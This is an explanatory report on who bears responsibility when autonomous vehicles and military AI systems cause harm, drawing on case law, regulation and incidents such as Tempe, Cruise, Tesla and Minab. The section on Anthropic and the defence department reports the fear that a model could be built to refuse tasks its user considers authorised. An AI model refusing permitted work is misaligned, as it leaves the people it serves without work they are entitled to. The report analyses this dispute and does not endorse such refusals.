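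In military use, the state also has several roles at once, because a defence ministry buys the equipment, uses it, writes most of the safety rules and investigates the accidents. This has some advantages. The ministry can refuse to pay for a truck until it sees the test results, and can quickly order every unit to stop using it. But an official who finds a fault may have to report it to people who need the truck next month. By contrast, California could suspend Cruise's permit fairly easily because the regulator didn't own or need the cars. Fining a ministry would achieve little, since it would only move public money between departments. Britain keeps its military safety regulator separate from the units it inspects, but both belong to the same ministry.

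An army has good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses while the weapon is in use. If it published that its drone overlooks lorries with striped tarpaulins, the enemy would cover its lorries with them. A road regulator that learns a car's detector misses crouching people can publish the fact, and other companies can then check their own cars. An army has much less reason to hide which official accepted the risk, or what an investigation found once engineers have fixed the fault, although secrecy about these can protect officials from embarrassment.

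Finally, military systems face an enemy who adapts and looks for ways to fool them, whereas a self-driving car faces only the occasional vandal or hacker. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons therefore requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Test results may be out of date within months, which makes it harder to establish what an officer should have foreseen. An enemy might also disguise civilian buses as military ones to draw a drone's fire. That would violate the law of war, but the army that launched the drone would still have had to take feasible precautions.

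### Human control in American defence and transport

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared American rules for weapons and road vehicles from 2012 to 2018. The defence department wanted more automation but required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Transportation, by contrast, announced in a 2018 policy document, AV 3.0, that federal vehicle rules would no longer assume that a driver was human or that anyone would be aboard. People feared losing control over killing, but many hoped that replacing human drivers would bring benefits.

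Firlej and Taeihagh divide human control into two types. Direct control is a person's ability to affect what the machine does while it is working, for example by steering it or aborting an attack. Indirect control comes from the design and includes testing, legal review and data recorders. It could also include ethical rules for how a car should act when it can't avoid a crash, though Firlej and Taeihagh found that regulators had developed hardly any.

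State rules for automated vehicles differed in what they required of people. Illinois and Connecticut required a driver who was ready to take over, but didn't specify which driving tasks the driver had to perform or when. Florida didn't require a driver in the vehicle at all. California allowed an empty car if a remote operator could step in, which Firlej and Taeihagh noted was similar to the American approach to autonomous weapons. Both approaches relied mainly on a well-tested design and kept a person as a last resort.

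They also found the military requirement weaker than it sounded. The 2012 directive gave little guidance on when an operator should override a weapon. On their reading, an urgent military need could justify waiving both the testing and the operator's ability to intervene, leaving the legal review as the only firm requirement. They used public documents, so they couldn't assess classified rules of engagement, and they didn't study whether the published rules worked.

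The rules have changed since then. The 2023 directive makes the services responsible for appropriate testing however they buy a weapon, although the Deputy Secretary can still waive the senior reviews. On the civil side, the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and in 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls.

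The bigger change is that civil rules now name who is responsible in place of the driver, which AV 3.0 left unclear. Britain has since chosen the authorised self-driving entity, and California sends its notices to the manufacturer. Armed forces still name individuals, so the contrast that Firlej and Taeihagh described is now partly between responsible officers and responsible companies.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

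Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act's recitals explain that national security remains the responsibility of member states, and that international law is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force.

That explanation is persuasive for an armed drone but much less so for software that assigns tasks to workers in an army depot, because the law of war barely covers warehouse safety. National rules or the purchase contract may cover it, but the Act doesn't require them to.

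Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some products with military uses. A company that sells the same task-allocation software to supermarkets and armies must make it comply, though the Act doesn't cover the army's own use. If the army lends a purely military system to a civilian agency for flood relief, the agency must ensure that the system complies. These rules are sensible, but they give companies a reason to sell a separate military version with fewer safeguards.

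The exclusion removes regulatory duties but doesn't by itself remove anyone's right to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive has no general military exclusion, so a pedestrian injured by a defective army truck in Antwerp could still claim from its manufacturer.

### American soldiers, civilians and contractors

American law restricts claims more directly. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members can't sue under the Act for injuries that arise from their service.

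Supporters of this Feres doctrine argue that soldiers receive medical care and disability benefits without proving fault, and that lawsuits over orders would damage discipline. But the Act's text contains no general bar on soldiers' claims, and the doctrine covers peacetime accidents that have little to do with discipline. Congress accepted part of this objection in 2019, when it let service members seek compensation from the defence department for malpractice in military hospitals, though they still can't take those claims to court.

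The Act itself excludes claims arising from the forces' combatant activities in time of war. The best argument for this exception is that judges are poorly placed to assess decisions made under fire, and commanders shouldn't hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. The objection is that an injured civilian then bears the loss from a decision made for the public's benefit. A separate exception excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. American forces sometimes make voluntary payments to victims abroad, but victims have no right to them.

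An injured person might therefore sue the company that made the equipment. The Supreme Court limited these claims in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned in a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. Under the resulting government contractor defence, state law can't hold a supplier liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

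- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about the dangers they involved.

The defence stops a jury from holding a company liable for doing what the government told it to do. Without it, suppliers would probably add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But *Feres* also barred the pilot's family from suing the government. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor*, asked who bears the harm when a contractor fails. Often it is the injured person, with whatever help military benefits provide.

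In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to contractors who disobey the military. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and killed five people. An army investigation blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier who fractured his skull when he confronted the bomber, sued the company. The court ruled six to three that federal law didn't block his claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. It added that the combatant activities exception doesn't itself cover contractors.

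Justice Alito, in dissent, warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military's decision to let a former Taliban member work on the base. The company might demand sensitive documents and question commanders, and a jury could judge wartime policy. The concern is serious, but courts have other ways to protect secrets, and the majority's rule gives contractors a reason to follow instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing.

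In the judgment, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the *Boyle* defence generally doesn't protect a stock model, or a product whose specifications didn't cover the alleged defect. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool, the manufacturer still has to make it safe. This could matter a good deal for autonomous systems. An army might specify what share of pedestrians a truck must detect, but not how to train the detector. A supplier that trained it on poor images would then have a weak defence.

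The result might be different if the army ordered the supplier to turn off the truck's laser sensors because enemy troops could see the lasers with night-vision equipment. The supplier could be protected if it followed precise instructions and had warned that the truck would fail to detect more people. This gives suppliers a strong reason to put known weaknesses in writing.

### British combat immunity

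British soldiers have generally been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, when Parliament suspended an older bar on such claims. Combat immunity, which is narrower than the Feres doctrine, still protects the ministry from negligence claims over what its forces do during active operations against an enemy. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), a soldier claimed that his sergeant had damaged his hearing by carelessly firing a howitzer during the 1991 Gulf War. The Court of Appeal held that the sergeant owed him no duty of care in battle.

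A gun crew under fire can't reasonably be expected to follow ordinary workplace safety rules, but the combat immunity that protects them could also shield people in offices who have time to think. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), families of soldiers killed in Iraq argued that the ministry had supplied poorly protected Land Rovers and had failed to fit tanks with equipment to prevent friendly fire. The Supreme Court decided by four to three that the claims could go to trial, because the immunity doesn't automatically cover earlier decisions about training and equipment. It also warned judges not to impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces.

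Software makes this distinction harder to apply. A driverless truck may make a mistake in battle, but engineers wrote and tested its software in peacetime. Courts excuse soldiers partly because soldiers have to decide quickly, in fear and confusion, and engineers writing software don't work under those conditions. A court could therefore reasonably treat many of the truck's mistakes as the result of decisions about equipment. A ministry would reply that the commander chose to use the truck there and then, and that a court can't assess the software without assessing that choice. No British court has settled the question.

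English law has no general equivalent of the *Boyle* defence, so a British supplier can't escape liability merely by showing that the ministry approved the design.

### One truck in three settings

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a driverless truck that often fails to recognise people who are kneeling. A British haulier buys one, and the British Army buys 50 of the same model.

The haulier's truck hits a woman who is kneeling beside her car to change a tyre. If the truck is an authorised vehicle, its authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the driving. The licensed operator answers for overseeing the journey, and the insurer compensates the woman.

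Now suppose an army truck carrying food between two barracks hits her. The army doesn't need motor insurance for a vehicle in the public service of the Crown, so the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the owner of an uninsured Crown vehicle liable. The woman could therefore claim from the ministry without proving fault.

This works only if the truck is still an authorised automated vehicle. If the army had turned off the laser sensors or installed its own convoy software, the truck might no longer match its authorisation, and she would probably have to prove negligence. It is also unclear who the altered truck's self-driving entity would be, or whether the ministry could license itself as the operator. Ministers haven't yet made the regulations that could settle these questions. They should treat army trucks on routine journeys like any other trucks, and limit exemptions to emergencies.

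The army then sends one of the trucks to carry ammunition through a village abroad, and it hits a kneeling villager while the convoy is under fire. British road law doesn't apply there. The truck wasn't attacking anybody, so the rules on distinction and proportionality don't fit the accident well. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, but nobody has defined what that means for a driverless truck.

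Combat immunity would probably defeat a claim about the officer's decision to drive through the village, but a claim about the decision to buy trucks with a known fault would have a better chance. The villager could also sue the manufacturer, although an English court might have to apply the law of the country where the accident happened.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, even autonomous ones, so an American army truck wouldn't need senior review unless the army turned it into a weapon. Ordinary military safety rules would still apply. The injured person's claim against the government would depend heavily on who they were.

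| Injured person | Claim against the British government | Claim against the American government |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at home | Possible without proof of fault if the truck is authorised | Possible, but she must show an employee's negligence |
| Soldier on duty at home | Possible | Barred by *Feres* |
| Soldier in battle | Barred for battlefield decisions, perhaps not for earlier ones | Barred by *Feres* |
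| Foreign villager in battle | Barred for battlefield decisions, perhaps not for earlier ones | Barred by statute |

If a soldier had been driving, the American pedestrian could have argued that he drove carelessly. With no driver, she has to show that a government employee was careless in choosing, testing or maintaining the truck. The government could reply that choosing it was a policy decision, which the Federal Tort Claims Act also protects. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the Act doesn't allow claims without fault. Replacing the driver with software could therefore make her claim harder to prove, even if the software drove just as badly. Congress could fix this by making the government liable whenever one of its vehicles causes a crash while driving itself, as Britain has done for authorised vehicles.

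### Can a supplier limit military use?

Armies use many civil products that were not designed for war. Both sides in Ukraine have used small drones from the Chinese company DJI. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept reaching the front through other buyers. SpaceX had more control over its Starlink satellite service because the terminals need the company's network. In February 2023, its president said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. A supplier that can see how customers use its product and stop them is more responsible for what it allows than one that cannot track a drone after selling it.

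The AI company Anthropic and the American defence department disagreed over contractual limits on the use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for defence work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive explained that the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use.

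In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary announced that the company was a supply chain risk. A court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the defence department in a separate case under a different statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely.

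Neither court had to decide who would be responsible if Claude contributed to an unlawful killing, but the facts are relevant to that question. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used its model. It would therefore be hard to blame the company for a use it had prohibited and didn't know about. But the company knew a lot about how its model fails and had told the department, so an official who then put Claude in charge of a weapon could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

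The department's strongest argument is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. The defence secretary told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* agrees that public law should normally set the limits, but argues that national law may fall short of international human rights standards.

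A more practical objection is that the product may be unreliable for a lawful use. The law may allow an army to identify lorries with software, but not every model does this well. If the supplier gives up its right to prohibit a use, the department's duty to test the model for that use becomes more important.

The department may also want to remove technical safeguards. Lawfare reported that a January 2026 memo told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and argued that this covers safeguards built into the models as well as contract terms. The agency that buys for the rest of the federal government has proposed a similar requirement for civilian contracts. A safeguard that makes a model refuse a task might prevent a disaster or obstruct a legitimate operation, so the department may sometimes be right to remove it. If it does, it should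 record who made the decision and what the supplier had warned.

Such a record could also help the supplier use the *Boyle* defence. It would be less useful to a villager abroad, who isn't a party to the contract and may never learn that the record exists.

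## Can records and investigations show who was responsible?

Naming a responsible party in advance is of little use if nobody can later prove who or what was in control. The nurse on the motorway has a good defence if she can prove that her car was driving itself, but if nobody recorded that, the court has only her word for it. Without records, the port company could also deny that the operator had only two seconds' warning, and the captain could deny having read the test report.

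### What the machines record

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few readings when it senses a crash. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. Under the UN rule, the recorder keeps about five seconds of data from before the impact, including speed, braking and use of the accelerator, mostly at two readings a second. In December 2024 the American road safety regulator decided to extend the recording period in its own standard from five seconds to 20, with ten readings a second. The longer period would cover the nurse's entire ten-second handover.

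A car's event data recorder normally saves data when an airbag deploys or the car's speed suddenly changes by at least 8 km/h. A car that hits a pedestrian barely slows down, so its recorder may save nothing. These recorders also date from a time when a person was always driving, so they don't show whether the person or the automated system was driving.

UN Regulation No. 157 fills that gap for cars with automated lane keeping by requiring a data storage system for automated driving. The system records each time the automation turns on or off, issues a transition demand, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure, and each time the driver overrides the automation. Each entry has a date and a time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. If several events fall in the same second, the record must show their order.

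If the nurse grabbed the wheel at 18:20:06 and hit the motorcyclist at 18:20:07, the entries would show that she had taken over first. They wouldn't show whether the car had already steered too close to him, because the UN rule doesn't require the system to store camera images or the car's position in its lane. The manufacturer may have that information in its own sensor data, if it kept any.

The right to read these records varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, the data in an event recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order. EU vehicle rules give the data to national authorities only for accident research and analysis. The UN regulation leaves access to the automated driving record to national law. Germany requires the car's keeper to have the data passed on to anyone who needs them for a claim after an accident. It normally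 limits storage to six months, but extends this to three years if there has been an accident. The German approach is a good model because an injured person can see the evidence before deciding whether to sue.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if a vehicle has several self-driving features, its authorisation must make it possible to tell which one is on at any moment. Ministers can also require companies to collect and share information, but they have not yet made the regulations needed to do so.

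The EU AI Act's logging duty is much looser. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Except for remote biometric identification, the Act doesn't list what the logs must include, so the ambulance service's logs might contain every ranking but not whether the dispatcher looked at the details before accepting one. A company could also lawfully delete its logs after six months, well before the time limit for a product liability claim. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation.

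EASA's concept paper for aviation is better on this point. The agency expects recordings good enough to explain afterwards what the AI did and how it interacted with the pilot.

Military rules usually call for "traceability", which mostly concerns how engineers built a system. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, so an investigator should be able to find out which pictures the engineers used to train the captain's drone. The directive's public text contains much less on what the drone or the launch screen must record during an attack. Few people are available to press for more detailed recording requirements. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled three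 of its ten posts by February 2026.

### Investigations without blame

Accident investigators and claimants' lawyers often want the same recording for different reasons. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standard on air accidents, makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. States must protect cockpit voice recordings and witness statements unless a competent authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. A pilot who fears prosecution will say less, and the information he withholds may lead to another fatal accident.

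The High Court in London had to strike this balance after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people. Police wanted the accident investigators' material for a criminal inquiry. In 2016 the court released cockpit film but protected what the pilot had told the investigators. The compromise was sensible because the film would have existed without an investigation, whereas the pilot might have spoken less freely if he had expected the police to read his answers. A jury later acquitted him of manslaughter.

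The separation can be expensive for victims. American law bars claimants in a civil case for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report, which gives its conclusion about the probable cause. They can use its investigators' factual reports, but have to pay their own experts to draw the conclusions again. English courts are more generous. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a claim over a passenger's death in a biplane, the Court of Appeal allowed the family to rely on the official accident report.

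Britain has had no independent body that investigates road crashes as its air accident investigators do for aircraft. Part 3 of the Automated Vehicles Act creates statutory inspectors to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They will have powers over people, premises and road traffic, they must report their findings, and impeding them will be an offence. The police can investigate the same crash for a prosecution, just as American safety investigators and a county prosecutor separately examined the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

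An inspector investigating the nurse's collision might find that many drivers wouldn't notice the car's alert in time. The manufacturer could then fix every car of that model, even if the nurse had heard the alert and ignored it. The motorcyclist would lose little from the no-blame rule, because the insurer pays him regardless of fault. The nurse could lose more, because she has to prove her immunity in a criminal court and the Act protects information that the inspectors gather. She may therefore struggle to obtain some of the evidence that would help her.

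### Tesla's crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was legally the driver throughout.

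*Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on evidence that the company should have been able to produce. The claimants accused Tesla of hiding or losing video and data from the seconds before the crash. An expert they hired recovered the data from the car. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data were there. Such records were useful to both sides, because Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and the claimants argued that the system should have warned him and braked.

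In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the claimants. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it.

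Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The owners of the tugs without radios made a similar argument and lost, which weakens this objection.

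The size of the punitive award is more open to challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

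Whatever the court decides about the money, the case shows that claimants can struggle to get the evidence they need. These claimants got the data only because the car's computer had survived and they could afford an expert who knew where to look. The EU's new presumption against defendants who fail to disclose evidence would have made it riskier for Tesla not to produce the data.

### What Cruise left out

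A regulator can also lack evidence, even when it has the power to take a company's cars off the road. In the San Francisco collision of 2 October 2023, the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, and planned to let the video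 "speak for itself". The firm found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof of a plan to deceive them.

The company's early written reports to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later. The fines were small compared with the billions of dollars the company had spent, so the suspended permit and the loss of trust probably caused most of the harm to the company.

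In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, had proposed a remedy for this sort of silence: companies would owe the regulator a duty of candour about safety, backed by criminal offences. A company would have to give a full and truthful account when it applied for authorisation and while its vehicles were on the road. Under such a duty, a company could not excuse its silence by saying that an official could have noticed the dragging in a video.

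Parliament adopted much of the idea. The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence to give false safety information or to withhold safety information, with a more serious offence if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable, and so can the person a company nominates to answer for its information. That should make it less likely that a problem goes unreported because every employee who knows about it assumes somebody else will report it. How much a company must volunteer will depend on regulations ministers have not yet made. The company owes this duty to the regulator, so an injured person may still have to go to court to get the same information.

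### Who investigates a military attack?

Armed forces usually investigate themselves. When a strike may have killed civilians, an American commander can appoint an officer to investigate, and commanders can then use the report to decide whether to discipline anyone. The same inquiry may therefore serve both to learn lessons and to assign blame, which gives the people involved less reason to be frank.

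The defence department largely decides what is published. It released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on the Kunduz hospital attack. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, it gave a public briefing but classified the report, and The New York Times had to sue to obtain part of it.

Britain comes closer to the civil model for accidents. Its service inquiries don't assign blame, and the Ministry of Defence publishes many of their reports. In 2018 a Watchkeeper, an army surveillance drone, automatically abandoned a landing in Wales and began to climb. An operator cut the engine because he thought the drone was running off the runway, and it crashed. The inquiry examined both his decision and why the software had abandoned the landing. But these inquiries mainly concern harm to the forces' own people and equipment, so the evacuees' families couldn't count on one.

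### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 120 children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but an official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) said a preliminary American assessment had found it at fault. Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime.

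American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and runs on software from Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified high-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help.

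Most of what the public knows about the American inquiry comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts agree that outdated intelligence was a large part of the problem. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a note that went unseen.

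AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was the more likely cause. By September, Bloomberg's sources were also blaming compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the site, some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

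These explanations are compatible. The software worked from a bad record, and people approving targets at that speed had little chance to notice the playground.

No published finding establishes who made the decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. But an officer who approved one entry on a long list could have caused the strike without deserving most of the blame. To judge the officer's share of the blame, an investigator would need to know what Maven had displayed, how long the officer had to check it, and why nobody had corrected the database.

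The inquiry may have answered these questions. Investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. The local broadcaster KEYT reported that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received the findings in April. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That reasonably explains a few extra months, but Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, which is much harder to defend. The department still hadn't announced a release date on 23 October, although the White House had promised in March to publish a full report, according to Amnesty International USA.

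In June, President Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that he didn't think the United States was responsible. The Associated Press, in a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), could not establish how many munitions had hit the school or compile a complete list of the dead. The American military holds the data, so the families can't hire an expert to recover it, as the claimants in Florida did.

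The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission had asked American officials for information and a meeting but received no reply, so it reached that conclusion without hearing from the people who chose the target.

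## Can the person named as responsible do what the rules expect?

Records can show how long a supervisor had to act, but not whether an ordinary person could have acted in that time. Most of the rules assume that the person could: that the nurse will resume driving within ten seconds, that a ship's master ashore will respond to an alert, and that an officer will notice when a recommended target is a school. Psychologists have studied this assumption for decades, and accident investigators have seen cases in which it was wrong.

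### Taking back the wheel

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) searched 8,446 articles and combined the results of 51 experiments on cars whose drivers may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. The experiments measured how quickly people took over and how well they then drove. The review examined how these results varied with how much time drivers had, what they had been doing beforehand and what extra information the car gave them.

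People took over less well when they had been doing something else, particularly something that needed the same abilities as driving. There was weak evidence that shorter handover periods made performance worse, and the extra information made no difference. Reading occupies the eyes, so it should interfere more than listening to the radio, yet the British rules would let the nurse read on the car's built-in screen. After the screen switches off, she still has to find out where the motorcyclist is.

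Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in an earlier meta-analysis that people with more time generally respond more slowly but drive better afterwards. Response times also vary widely between people. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. A ten-second limit would have been too short for the slowest drivers, though they might have responded faster if they had known about it.

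Regulators can't solve the problem just by giving drivers more time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, warns that too short a period endangers people and too long a period makes them less alert. Much of this research also uses simulators, in which volunteers expect something to happen within the hour, so a commuter who hasn't had an alert for six months may do worse.

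Findings are less consistent for partially automated cars, which the driver must supervise constantly. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies disagreed about how this automation affects mental workload.

### The crash in Tempe

The safety driver of a test vehicle may get no useful alert and has to notice the danger herself. On the evening of 18 March 2018, safety driver Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software, on a set route through Tempe, Arizona. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

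The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
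| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then settles on "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" again and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and starts a one-second delay before acting | Still looking down |
| 1 | Continues the delay | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
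| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. But the car gave no alert when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

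Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It concluded that the probable cause was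 her failure to watch the road.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment and supervision. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, and the unit's head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as further factors.

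The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make the human a less reliable backup. Uber should therefore have expected lapses of attention, but complacency is a weak excuse for Vasquez's decision to stream a television show.

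Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, and Ryan and colleagues consider the settlement a missed opportunity to test the civil law.

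Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash that killed Herzberg, with several changes, most of which it could have made before the crash. It put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras to alert the driver and inform a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

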